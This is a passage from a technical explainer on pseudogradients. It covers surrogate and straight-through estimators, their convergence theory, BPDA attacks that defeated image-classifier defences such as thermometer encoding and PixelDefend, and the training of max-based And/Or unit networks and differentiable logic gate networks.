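The units in a spiking network send a pulse when their input crosses a threshold. Researchers who study these networks usually call a pseudogradient a "surrogate gradient". Gygax and Zenke (2024) define it in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* as the result of applying the chain rule with the derivative of a smooth function in place of the threshold's derivative.

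In BPDA, the version of pseudogradients used for attacks, Athalye and colleagues require the pseudoderivative to come from a differentiable function whose output is close to the real layer's. Pseudogradients in general don't have to meet this condition. For example, de Alfaro's pseudoderivative for $e^{-z}$ is the derivative of a function that falls without limit, while $e^{-z}$ itself levels off at zero.

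### An older meaning, and the small-step argument

The word "pseudogradient" is older than any of this. Tsypkin and Polyak (1973), in *Pseudogradient adaptation and training algorithms*, used it for a direction, possibly random, that does not disagree with the gradient on average. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, restate the definition for a process that tries to lower a smooth function $J(w)$ by taking steps $w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma_t s_t$. The direction $s_t$ is a pseudogradient of $J$ if

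$$\nabla J(w_t)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[s_t] \ge 0$$

If this inner product is positive, the average direction makes an angle of less than 90° with the gradient. By the accompanying theorem, $J(w_t)$ converges to a limit with probability 1 if $J$ has a lower bound, its gradient does not change too abruptly, and the average squared length of $s_t$ is finite. The step sizes $\gamma_t$ must also have an infinite sum, and their squares must have a finite sum.

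A direction can meet Tsypkin and Polyak's definition without meeting de Alfaro's, and vice versa, because the first depends on the direction and the second on how it was computed. For example, Sokolov and colleagues train a translation system that tries one translation at a time and receives only a score for it. Their update equals the gradient on average, so it is a pseudogradient in Tsypkin and Polyak's sense, but it involves no false derivative. A false derivative can also produce a direction whose inner product with the gradient is negative, which fails Tsypkin and Polyak's definition.

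The older theory does explain why a false derivative can work when the true gradient is informative. It rests on an inequality that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, derive in a few lines. For an attacker who wants to raise the loss by taking a step $\eta s$, it becomes

$$J(x + \eta s) \ge J(x) + \eta\, \nabla J(x)^\top s - \frac{L}{2}\, \eta^2 \|s\|^2$$

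where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The gain is proportional to η and the possible loss to η², so the gain wins if η is small enough. If the inner product is positive, any step with $\eta < 2\,\nabla J^\top s / (L\|s\|^2)$ raises the loss. Suppose that the gradient is (3, 1), the pseudogradient is (1, 2) and $L = 10$. The pseudogradient gets the relative importance of the two inputs backwards, but the inner product is 5, so any η below 0.2 works.

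The definition does not guarantee that a series of steps will lower the function. Let $J$ be half the squared distance from the origin in a plane, and let $s_t$ always be the gradient turned through 90°. Their inner product is zero, which the definition permits. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the point spirals outwards and $J$ rises towards about 3.7 times its starting value. To exclude such cases, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis require the inner product to be at least a fixed fraction of the gradient's squared length, and they limit the length of $s_t$. They prove that either the function falls without limit or its gradient tends to zero.

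None of this helps with the staircase, because its gradient is zero. The inner product with every direction is therefore zero, so the right direction and its opposite both satisfy the definition.

### What signed steps change

FGSM and I-FGSM use only the sign of each entry. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $s$ the pseudogradient. If $s$ has no zero entries, a signed step of size ε changes the loss by approximately

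$$\varepsilon \sum_i g_i\, \mathrm{sign}(s_i) = \varepsilon \left( \sum_{\text{signs agree}} |g_i| \; - \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_i| \right)$$

A pseudogradient therefore works as well as the true gradient if all its entries have the right sign, even if they all have the wrong size. A few wrong signs do limited harm. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 784 pixels, getting every sign right raised the score by 3.92. If all the weights have equal size, getting 95% of the signs right raises it by about 3.5, and getting 60% right raises it by about 0.8, which is still more than five times the typical change from random signs.

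A positive inner product between the gradient and the pseudogradient does not guarantee that a signed step raises the loss. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1, 1) and the pseudogradient is (10, −1, −1). Their inner product is 8, so a small step along the pseudogradient raises the loss. But the signed step has direction (1, −1, −1), whose inner product with the gradient is −1, so a small signed step lowers the loss.

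A pseudoderivative can give a pixel's gradient the wrong sign even if it always has the same sign as the derivative it replaces. A pixel usually affects the loss through many units, and backpropagation adds up their contributions. Suppose one unit contributes 0.1 to the pixel's gradient and another contributes −0.5. The total is −0.4, so the attack should darken the pixel. If pseudoderivatives change the contributions to 0.5 and −0.4, the total is 0.1 and the attack brightens it.

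I-FGSM moves a pixel by the full step even if its gradient entry is only 10⁻⁸, but doesn't move it if the entry is zero. An operation such as the maximum, which passes its gradient back to only one input, can therefore prevent the attack from using most of the change that ε permits. A pseudoderivative that passes even a little gradient to the other inputs lets the attack move many more pixels.

### Averaging a flat function over noise

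A false derivative can be the true derivative of a related function, even where the true gradient is zero. Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, treat every straight-through estimator this way. The real operation has steps, but adding random noise to its input makes its average output smooth, and the pseudoderivative is the slope of that average.

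Take rounding down, $\lfloor x \rfloor$. Write $x = n + \delta$, where $n$ is a whole number and δ is at least 0 and less than 1. Let $U$ be a random number spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Then $\lfloor x + U \rfloor$ is $n + 1$ if $U \ge 1 - \delta$, which has probability δ, and $n$ otherwise. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\lfloor x + U \rfloor = (1 - \delta)\,n + \delta\,(n + 1) = n + \delta = x$$

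For example, 2.3 becomes 2 with probability 70% and 3 with probability 30%, which averages 2.3. The average output equals the input, so its derivative is exactly 1. *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* (2025) gives the same proof in the form of a short integral. If the noise is centred on zero, running from −½ to ½, the average is $x - ½$, which has the same slope. Scaled down by ten, this average is the straight line through the middle of the steps, the same line that exposed the staircase classifier as fragile.

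A threshold works in a similar way. Let $H(u - \theta)$ be 1 if $u$ exceeds the threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and add noise ξ with probability density $p$ to $u$. The average output is the probability that the noise carries $u$ over the threshold, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,H(u + \xi - \theta) = \Pr(\xi > \theta - u), \qquad \frac{d}{du}\,\mathbb{E}\,H(u + \xi - \theta) = p(\theta - u)$$

The derivative of a noisy threshold's average output is the density of the noise. If the noise has a logistic distribution, the average output is the S-shaped logistic function σ. Gygax and Zenke show that the derivative of σ, a common choice of surrogate, is the exact derivative of a single noisy unit's average output. Noise spread evenly from −½ to ½ gives a derivative of 1 within ½ of the threshold and 0 beyond.

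The identity function is an exact noise average of rounding, which has infinitely many steps, but not of a single threshold or a staircase with finitely many steps. The total area under a noise density is 1, so no noise can give the average of either of those two a derivative of 1 everywhere.

Experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that this matters. They trained networks whose activations were staircases with a few levels, flat below zero and above the top step. They compared three stand-ins on the backward pass: the identity, a ReLU (flat below zero) and a clipped ReLU (flat at both ends, like the real function). The activations had either 2 or 4 bits, which allow 4 or 16 levels. Accuracy on held-out images was as follows:

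| Network and dataset | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2 | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

The choice of stand-in hardly affected the small MNIST network, but it determined whether the deepest network learned properly. Yang and Aamodt cite work that attributes such differences to the initial weights and changes in the learning rate rather than to the stand-in. But initial weights can't easily explain another result from Yin and colleagues. When they started training from two good solutions found with the other stand-ins, using the identity and a tiny learning rate, the loss rose within 20 passes through the data.

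### From one operation to a whole network

Averaging over noise gives an exact derivative for one operation, but the loss also depends on the layers that follow. The pseudogradient uses the slope of those layers at the value the operation produced, while the slope of the averaged loss depends on how much the loss differs between one step and the next.

In the fragile staircase classifier, the loss is 0.31 when the rounded input is 0.4 and 1.31 when it is 0.5. With noise added before rounding, the average loss rises in a straight line between these values as $x$ goes from 0.4 to 0.5, a slope of 10. The pseudogradient was 5.4, only about half the exact slope, but it has the right sign, so FGSM takes the same step.

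The pseudogradient can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit outputs $h = 0$ or $h = 1$ and the loss is $(h - 0.4)^2$. Switching the unit on raises the loss from 0.16 to 0.36, so an attacker should try to switch it on. But the slope at $h = 0$ is −0.8, so the pseudogradient leads the attacker to keep it off. Bengio and colleagues say that the straight-through estimator is biased but has the right sign for a single layer, though this isn't guaranteed when it passes through more hidden layers. The single-layer claim seems to assume that the loss only rises or only falls between the unit's two outputs. Here it falls and then rises, and a network's later layers can easily produce a loss that does the same.

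Gygax and Zenke explain that the exact gradient of the average loss requires averaging over the noise in the whole network at once, which prevents the use of the chain rule. Averaging layer by layer is a different calculation. They find some theoretical support for surrogate gradients in stochastic automatic differentiation, a method for differentiating programs that make random choices. In networks with random units, surrogate gradients match a version of this method that accepts some bias to make backpropagation possible.

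A biased gradient estimate can train a network better than an unbiased one. Bengio and colleagues trained an MNIST network in which 2,000 random on-off units determined which parts of the computation to use. An unbiased estimate, which multiplies the loss by the difference between each unit's output and its probability of being on, gave a test error of 1.89%. The biased straight-through estimator gave 1.39%, the lowest error of the methods compared. Unbiased estimates of this kind tend to be noisy, which can hurt training more than a modest systematic error does.

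Yin and colleagues proved a stronger result for a small network with one layer of threshold units, one layer of ordinary weights, and Gaussian inputs. The loss's gradient with respect to the first layer's weights is zero for nearly every individual input. But the loss averaged over all inputs is smooth in those weights, because changing a weight slightly changes the output for a small share of inputs. The average pseudogradient has a non-negative inner product with the gradient of this averaged loss. With a ReLU or clipped ReLU as the stand-in and small enough steps, training lowers the averaged loss at every step and approaches either a minimum or a point where the gradient of that loss is zero.

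With the identity, the inner product is also non-negative, yet training can fail. Near certain local minima the inner product shrinks towards zero while the pseudogradient does not, so the η² term in the small-step inequality outweighs the gain and training moves away from the minimum. This is less of a problem for an attacker, who needs only one misclassified image anywhere along the path. But the attacker can't rely on the theorem, because the theorem concerns an average over many inputs and an attack works on a single image.

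How often the straight-through estimator goes wrong in large networks is an empirical question. Yang and Aamodt think it is mostly right, with occasional errors that can make weights oscillate around a rounding boundary. They corrected it by mixing its direction with a random one, measuring the real loss a short distance forwards and backwards along the combined direction, and scaling or reversing the step accordingly. This requires two extra forward passes per step. With the same number of training steps, it improved accuracy by 1–8% on two small image transformers and by 1–2% on two ResNets. Gains of this size suggest the uncorrected direction was useful but imperfect.

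### BPDA against real defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these ideas to attacks in 2018. Many of the defences they studied had the form $f(g(x))$, where a processing step $g$ cleans up the image before an ordinary classifier $f$ sees it. Cleaning should not change the image much, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the derivative of $g$ should be roughly that of the identity. At a given image $\hat x$, the attacker therefore uses

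$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x = \hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies the resulting step to the uncleaned one. This is the straight-through estimator applied to a whole preprocessing stage, which is treated as the identity function on the backward pass. In the general form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker can replace the identity with any differentiable function that approximates a layer that has no useful gradient.

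Of the input transformations described earlier, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels needed only the identity as a substitute on the backward pass. Cropping and rescaling are differentiable but random, so Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices with expectation over transformation. Quilting required both methods, as did a transformation that drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. The defence's designers had attributed its resistance largely to attackers not knowing the random choices. With a permitted root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value, the attacks made the classifier give every image tested the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

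The same approach works on PixelDefend because it searches for a more probable image only within a small distance of its input. Its output therefore stays close to its input, however complicated the search is. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

### Thermometer encoding, step by step

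Thermometer encoding does not return an image, so the identity can't stand in for it. It replaces each pixel value $x$ with a row of $l$ binary digits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.68 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. A small change to the pixel now either does nothing or flips a digit, so the derivative is zero except at the jumps. Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in on the backward pass:

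$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

For 0.68 it gives 0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18, 0.08 and four zeros. Rounding each number up recovers the code. (The published formula rounds down, which would make every digit zero, but this slip does not affect the derivative of the stand-in.) The derivative of $\hat\tau(x)_k$ is 1 for each level below the pixel's value and 0 for each level above it. The pseudogradient for the pixel is therefore the sum of the ordinary gradient entries for the digits that are on:

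$$\frac{\tilde\partial J}{\partial x} = \sum_{k\,:\,k/l < x} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \tau_k}$$

This is a crude approximation. Suppose the first seven gradient entries are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.5. The first six add up to 0.4, so the attack brightens the pixel. With ε = 0.031, the pixel can rise from 0.68 to 0.711, which switches on the seventh digit. That digit's entry is −0.5, so switching it on probably lowers the loss. The attack has gone the wrong way because the pseudogradient includes six digits that brightening can't change and omits the one it can. A stand-in based on the noise-averaging argument would have a slope only near each boundary.

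Athalye and colleagues found that slightly inaccurate gradients still led to adversarial examples over many iterations, although BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

The designers had tested the encoding with logit-space projected gradient ascent, their own attack on the discrete codes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under that attack but 0% under BPDA, and only 1% under BPDA at half that ε. The designers also reported 80% accuracy for a network trained against their attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the same attack, but BPDA reduced the network's accuracy to 30%.

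Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept about 47% accuracy under a strong attack, so adding the encoding made accuracy worse. According to Athalye and colleagues, this happened because the network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### Why the forward pass must stay real

Athalye and colleagues report that replacing the layer on both passes and attacking the resulting smooth network was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding. The same method did work for the one-input staircase.

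Keeping PixelDefend on the forward pass probably makes the attack stronger because the attacker computes the gradient at the purified image, so the next step depends on which changes survived purification. Replacing PixelDefend with the identity on both passes leaves the defence out of the attack. The attack then finds images that fool the bare classifier, and the real purifier may undo the changes.

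With thermometer encoding, a smooth forward pass would feed the classifier values such as 0.08 and 0.58. The classifier has only received zeros and ones, so its gradient at such values may have little to do with its behaviour on real codes. If the forward pass uses the real encoding, all the later derivatives are computed at values that the network actually uses.

### Where pseudogradients fail

A pseudogradient can be zero where the true gradient is not. In the example of the pixel that affects the loss through two units, the true contributions were 0.1 and −0.5. If false derivatives change these to 0.4 and −0.4, they cancel, and a signed attack leaves the pixel unchanged even though darkening it would raise the loss. The same effect can stall training at a point that is not a minimum. De Alfaro acknowledges this but calls it exceedingly rare in practice. Agrawal and colleagues experimented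 with a parameter that gradually turns the pseudogradient into the true gradient during training.

A pseudogradient also need not be the gradient of any function. Yin and colleagues make this point about the straight-through estimator, and Gygax and Zenke make it about surrogate gradients. A small example is $F(x, y) = H(x)\,y$, where $H(x)$ is 1 for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. The straight-through estimator treats the derivative of $H$ as 1, so the pseudogradient is $(y,\ H(x))$. Now go around a square:

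| Move | Change predicted by the pseudogradient | Real change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 1) to (2, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) to (2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The predicted changes add up to a gain of 1, but the path ends where it began, so any function's net change along it must be 0. A pseudogradient therefore need not be the gradient of any function, even a smoothed version of the loss, and the usual arguments that gradient ascent makes progress do not apply. An attack can keep moving without raising the real loss. A careful attacker records the real loss at every step and keeps the best image found, which adds almost no computation because the forward pass already computes that loss.

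Even a pseudogradient that points the right way at every step leads only to a local maximum of the loss, as an exact gradient does. Accuracy under a pseudogradient attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better pseudogradient or a longer search may lower that bound. The 30% accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network under BPDA and the 55% accuracy of Defense-GAN are both upper bounds of this kind.

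## How do pseudogradients make And- and Or-like networks trainable?

De Alfaro first used pseudoderivatives to train networks rather than attack them. Tiny changes to the inputs add up in a weighted sum, so he replaced the sum with a maximum, which lets only one input at a time determine a unit's output. Networks of these units can classify handwritten digits well, but gradient descent with the true derivatives does not find the weights they need.

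### The And unit and its negation

De Alfaro's unit, which he called RBFI, has two weights for each input: a centre $w_i$ and a non-negative scale $u_i$. Its output is

$$U(x) = \exp\left(-\max_i \left(u_i(x_i - w_i)\right)^2\right)$$

In RBFI, RBF stands for radial basis function, an older kind of unit whose output falls as the Euclidean distance from a centre grows, and I stands for the infinity norm. Agrawal and colleagues renamed the unit MWD, for "max of weighted distance".

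A unit with two inputs, centres of 1 and scales of 3 behaves like an And gate. If both inputs are 1, every distance is zero and the output is 1. If either input is 0, the largest squared distance is 9 and the output is $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001. With centres of 1 and 0, the unit computes "the first and not the second". An input with a scale near zero has almost no effect. At 0.01, the smallest scale allowed in the experiments, an input can lower the output by no more than 0.0001.

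The negated unit outputs $1 - U(x)$. With both centres at 0, its output is close to 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it acts as an Or gate. With both centres at 1, it acts as a Nand gate ("not both"). De Alfaro calls the negated unit Or and Agrawal and colleagues call it Nand, but the formula is the same.

Since $e^{-z}$ falls as $z$ rises, the largest distance gives the smallest exponential:

$$\exp(-\max_i z_i) = \min_i e^{-z_i}, \qquad z_i = \left(u_i(x_i - w_i)\right)^2$$

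The And unit scores each input by how close it is to its centre and outputs the lowest score. The minimum is a standard version of And in fuzzy logic, where truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The negated unit outputs the maximum of $1 - e^{-z_i}$, and the maximum is the corresponding version of Or.

The slope of the unit's output with respect to any input is at most $\sqrt{2/e}\,u_i$, or about $0.86\,u_i$. If every input moves by the same small amount, the output still changes at a rate no greater than 0.86 times the largest scale, however many inputs there are. In a ReLU unit the corresponding rate is the sum of all the absolute weights. (De Alfaro prints the slope as $(2/e)\,u_i^2$, the square of the correct value. This seems to be a slip in the text only, because his reported bound of 43.7 for a four-layer network with scales up to 3 is almost exactly $2.57^4$, which the correct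 formula gives.)

### Two obstacles to training

Write $y$ for the largest $z_i$. The chain rule gives the derivative of the output with respect to a centre as a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_i} = \left(-e^{-y}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} \cdot \left(-2u_i^2(x_i - w_i)\right)$$

The first factor is tiny unless the input is near the centre, so a unit that starts in the wrong part of the input space gets almost no signal to move it. In the experiments, the inputs and centres lay between 0 and 1 and the scales went up to 3, so $y$ could reach 9. The problem compounds with depth. In four layers with $y = 4$ in each, the exponentials alone multiply the signal by about $10^{-7}$.

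The second factor is 1 for the input with the largest distance and 0 for all the others. A first-layer unit on MNIST has 784 inputs, each with a centre and a scale, which makes 1,568 weights. Barring ties, each image provides feedback for only the two weights of a single pixel. Agrawal and colleagues say that this slows training and can make it unstable.

### The two false derivatives

For the derivative of $e^{-z}$, which is $-e^{-z}$, de Alfaro substitutes

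$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+z}}$$

The sizes of the two compare as follows:

| Weighted distance $\sqrt{z}$ | True derivative | Pseudoderivative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.707 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.447 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.316 | 2,560 |

The derivative of $-2\sqrt{1+z}$ is $-1/\sqrt{1+z}$, so the backward pass treats the exponential as if it were this function. With 3 added, the function equals 1 at the centre, matching $e^{-z}$ in both value and slope. The two diverge as $z$ grows, and at $z = 9$ the function is −3.3, a value that no unit can output.

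The true slope with respect to the distance $r = \sqrt{z}$ has size $2re^{-r^2}$, which peaks at $r = 0.71$ and falls to 0.0007 by $r = 3$. The false slope, $2r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, rises towards 2 as $r$ grows, so a distant input pulls on the centre about as hard as one at a moderate distance. De Alfaro also tried $-(1+z)^{-\alpha}$ and found that values of α from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well. The pull grows with distance at the low end and slowly weakens at the high end, so a constant pull does not seem to be essential.

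For the maximum, de Alfaro replaces the ones and zeros with

$$\frac{\tilde\partial y}{\partial z_i} = e^{z_i - y}$$

The largest input still gets a derivative of 1, and the others get less the further they fall behind. If the squared distances are 4, 3.5, 1 and 0, the derivatives are 1, 0.61, 0.05 and 0.02. This is a softmax without the normalisation:

$$e^{z_i - y} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \cdot \sum_j e^{z_j - y}$$

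The fraction is the gradient of $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, a common smooth approximation of the maximum. Its entries always add up to 1, while those of de Alfaro's pseudogradient add up to anything from 1 to the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, one at $z = 4$ and the rest at 0.1, de Alfaro's pseudogradient gives each of the smaller inputs a derivative of only 0.02, but these add up to about 16.

Dropping the normalisation also means that no function has these derivatives. When $z_1$ is the larger of two inputs, they are 1 and $e^{z_2 - z_1}$. If they came from a single function, the rate at which the first changes with $z_2$ would equal the rate at which the second changes with $z_1$, but the first rate is 0 and the second is $-e^{z_2 - z_1}$. A steeper version, $e^{\beta(z_i - y)}$, approaches the true derivative as β grows. De Alfaro found that training worked well with many values of β and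 chose 1 for simplicity.

A small example shows both changes together. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 0.2, both centres are 1 and both scales are 2. The scaled squared distances are then 4 and 2.56, and the output is 0.018. The true derivatives of the output with respect to the two centres are −0.15 and 0, while the pseudogradients are −3.6 and −0.68. If the output needs to increase, both the true derivatives and the pseudogradients move the first centre down towards its input, but only the pseudogradients also move the second.

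For a single unit, the pseudogradient has a positive inner product with the true gradient, because the true gradient is nonzero only for the input with the largest distance, and the pseudogradient has the same sign there. This guarantee does not extend to a whole network.

### What the MNIST experiments found

De Alfaro flattened the MNIST images into lists of 784 numbers and trained fully connected networks for 30 passes through the data. The last layer contained Or units, and the other layers contained a random mix of And and Or units. In each pair of runs below, the network computes the same function on the forward pass and only the derivatives differ. The figures are mean accuracies, with the standard deviation across runs.

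| Units per layer | True gradient | Pseudogradient |
|---|---|---|
| 512-512-512-10 | 86.35% ± 0.75 | 96.79% ± 0.17 |
| 256-256-256-10 | 85.12% ± 1.07 | 96.63% ± 0.16 |
| 128-128-128-10 | 83.25% ± 1.34 | 95.80% ± 0.20 |
| 256-256-10 | 82.94% ± 1.64 | 95.60% ± 0.25 |
| 128-128-10 | 82.40% ± 3.72 | 95.00% ± 0.29 |

In the largest network, pseudogradients removed about three quarters of the errors made with true gradients. The true gradient led to worse weights, and in the smallest network it also made the result depend heavily on the random start. A lack of units doesn't explain the poor results with true gradients, because the smallest network trained with pseudogradients beat the largest one trained with true gradients by more than eight points. A lack of training time doesn't explain them either, because both methods had stopped improving.

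De Alfaro changed both derivatives at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes. He also used only one dataset and one optimiser, AdaDelta, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Another optimiser might narrow the gap, although none can recover feedback that is lost where the maximum's derivative is zero.

And- and Or-like networks trained with pseudogradients were less accurate than ReLU networks. The largest network with alternating And and Or layers reached 96.96% accuracy, about the same as a sigmoid network of that size (96.88%) but below a ReLU network (98.62%). Pseudogradients also worked in a deeper network. With six layers of 128 units and a final layer of 10, it reached 95.53% after 20 passes, while a ReLU network of the same shape reached 98.11% and a sigmoid network failed to train, at 11.24%. The extra layers did not visibly improve accuracy, since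 four layers of the same width had reached 95.80% with longer training.

Designers of digital circuits often alternate And and Or layers, and de Alfaro expected the same arrangement to help here. It made very little difference. In the largest network, three arrangements gave 96.79%, 96.87% and 96.96%, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.22. He reported having no good explanation, but a line of algebra supplies one. Suppose that a hidden unit outputs $1 - h$ instead of $h$. The next layer uses only the squared distance from its centre, and

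$$\left((1 - h) - w\right)^2 = \left(h - (1 - w)\right)^2$$

Moving the centre from $w$ to $1 - w$ therefore cancels the negation exactly. Any hidden And unit can become an Or unit without changing what the network can compute, so only the type of the last layer matters. The 128-128-10 results fit this closely. The two arrangements ending in Or units reached 95.00% and 94.94%, while the three ending in And units reached 94.22%, 94.25% and 94.26%.

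Because a pseudogradient can stall training, Agrawal and colleagues tried finishing training with true gradients. Switching once accuracy had levelled off raised accuracy on the training images but barely changed it on the test images. Gradually fading the pseudogradient into the true gradient did not help significantly either. The pseudogradient seems to matter mainly for bringing the units into useful positions, after which the remaining bias does little harm, at least on MNIST.

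De Alfaro also tried units based on the Euclidean distance. These add up the squared distances instead of taking a maximum, so every input gets its true share of the feedback. He was surprised to find them harder to train, even with his pseudoderivative for the exponential. The likely reason is that the sum can become large. If 784 inputs each contribute 0.1, the total is 78 and the output is about $10^{-34}$. A pseudoderivative can still send feedback through such a unit, but the output is too close to zero to give the next layer any useful information.

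Pseudogradients change only the derivatives, so these networks compute the same values in training as in use, and accuracy does not drop when training ends. The true derivatives are as flat and sparse for an attacker as for a trainer, which matters when measuring the networks' robustness.

### Smoothing the maximum: ℓ∞-distance networks

Another approach is to run a smoother network during training and use its true gradient. ℓ∞-distance networks show this most clearly, because their units resemble de Alfaro's without the exponential. Each unit outputs the largest distance itself, plus a learned constant $b$:

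$$f(x) = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b$$

There is no flat region, since the slope with respect to the furthest input is always 1 or −1. The maximum still sends feedback to one input only. The remedy is to replace it during training with the $p$-norm,

$$\|x - w\|_p = \left(\sum_i |x_i - w_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

and to raise the exponent $p$ as training proceeds. The derivative with respect to each input has size $(|x_i - w_i| / \|x - w\|_p)^{p-1}$. An input whose distance is 90% of the largest therefore gets 48% as much feedback as the furthest input at $p = 8$, but only 0.003% at $p = 100$. Early in training many inputs share the feedback, and later almost all of it goes to one.

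During training, the network computes a $p$-norm in place of the maximum, so its forward values differ from those of the intended network, but its derivatives are correct for the function it computes. For $n$ inputs, the $p$-norm is at least the maximum and at most $n^{1/p}$ times the maximum. If all 784 distances are 0.5, the norm is 1.15 at $p = 8$ and 0.503 at $p = 1000$. If $p has grown large enough, the final switch to the true maximum changes each unit's output very little, though the small changes can add up over many layers.

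The schedule resembles the fading that Agrawal and colleagues tried, since both move from feedback shared among inputs to feedback for a single input. But their forward pass used the real maximum throughout, while this schedule changes the forward pass as well as the gradient. The exponent therefore has to become large before the network computes the function its designer wants, whereas a pseudogradient can differ from the true gradient until the end of training.

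### Learning which of 16 gates to use

Differentiable logic gate networks go further, because after training they are digital circuits with no arithmetic inside the layers. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022), each unit has two inputs, which are picked at random and never change. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 possible gates, and training has to choose one for every unit.

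To make this choice differentiable, Petersen and colleagues extend each gate to inputs between 0 and 1. And becomes $ab$, Or becomes $a + b - ab$, and Xor, which is true if exactly one input is true, becomes $a + b - 2ab$. Each unit holds 16 weights, which a softmax turns into probabilities $p_i$, and its output is the weighted average of all the gates:

$$a' = \sum_{i=0}^{15} p_i\, g_i(a, b)$$

After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate. The output bits fall into one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group contains the most ones.

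During training, the forward values differ from those of the final circuit because each unit blends gates and receives fractions instead of bits. The derivatives are exact for this blended network. For example, if a unit gives And a probability of 60% and Or 40%, the blend outputs 0.4 for inputs of 1 and 0, but the final circuit uses And and outputs 0.

The blend is the average output of a unit whose gate and two input bits are chosen at random, provided that the two bits are independent. In a network, they often aren't. For example, if both inputs of an Xor gate come from the same earlier gate, the output must always be 0, but the formula gives 0.5 when $a = b = 0.5$.

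On MNIST, the trained network and the final circuit differed by less than 0.1%, and the circuit reached 98.47% accuracy with 384,000 gates. On CIFAR-10, the largest network had 5.12 million gates and reached 62.14%.

Vanishing gradients made these networks hard to train beyond about six layers. The gradients vanish because the 16 gates form eight pairs, each a gate and its negation, and the outputs of each pair add up to 1. If all 16 probabilities are equal, the blend is therefore 0.5 for every input and its derivative is exactly zero. With random starting weights the gradient isn't zero, but *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) reports that each gate shrinks it to between 0.1 and 0.2 of its size. At 0.2, about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ of the gradient remains after fifteen layers.

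Their solution changes each unit's initial probabilities and keeps the derivatives the same. Each unit starts with a probability of about 90% on the gate that passes on its first input, so about 90% of the gradient gets through each layer and about a fifth remains after fifteen layers. On CIFAR-10, a network with fifteen trainable layers reached 84.99% accuracy with this initialization and 76.18% with the random one. They also replaced individual gates with small trees of gates that slide across the image like the filters in a convolutional network. The largest such network reached 86.29% with 61 million gates.

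### Minimum and maximum in place of products

Besides the product, fuzzy logic offers the minimum as a way to extend And to fractions, and the maximum for Or. The minimum of two numbers exceeds 0.5 exactly when both do, so rounding at 0.5 before taking the minimum gives the same result as rounding afterwards. The same holds for the maximum and, apart from ties, for negation. When training ends, a circuit built only from these three operations therefore gives the same final bits whether its inputs or its outputs are rounded. This isn't true of products. Two inputs of 0.6 both round to 1, so the And gate should output 1, but their product is 0.36, which rounds to 0.

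The minimum sends feedback to only one input. The product sends some to every input, but the amount shrinks rapidly as the number of inputs grows. With 784 inputs at 0.9, each derivative is about $10^{-36}$. An And over hundreds of inputs is therefore almost untrainable with the true derivatives of either operator. De Alfaro's pseudogradient, $e^{z_i - y}$, lies between the two.

The sparse feedback of the maximum does little harm when there are few inputs. The convolutional logic networks take the maximum of each 2 × 2 block of outputs, with no learned weights, and pass the true derivative back only through the largest of the four. Removing this step lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.99% to 81.45%. Petersen and colleagues count the sparse feedback as an advantage because it saves memory. The sparsity also does less harm because each tree of gates appears at many positions in the image,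 so a tree that gets no feedback at one position will usually get some at another.

Minimum and maximum leave no rounding gap in a fixed circuit, but choosing the gates still creates a gap. If a unit blends And with Or during training, it produces an output that neither gate would. The class scores can also change, because the network adds up fractions during training but counts ones after training.

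### The discretisation gap

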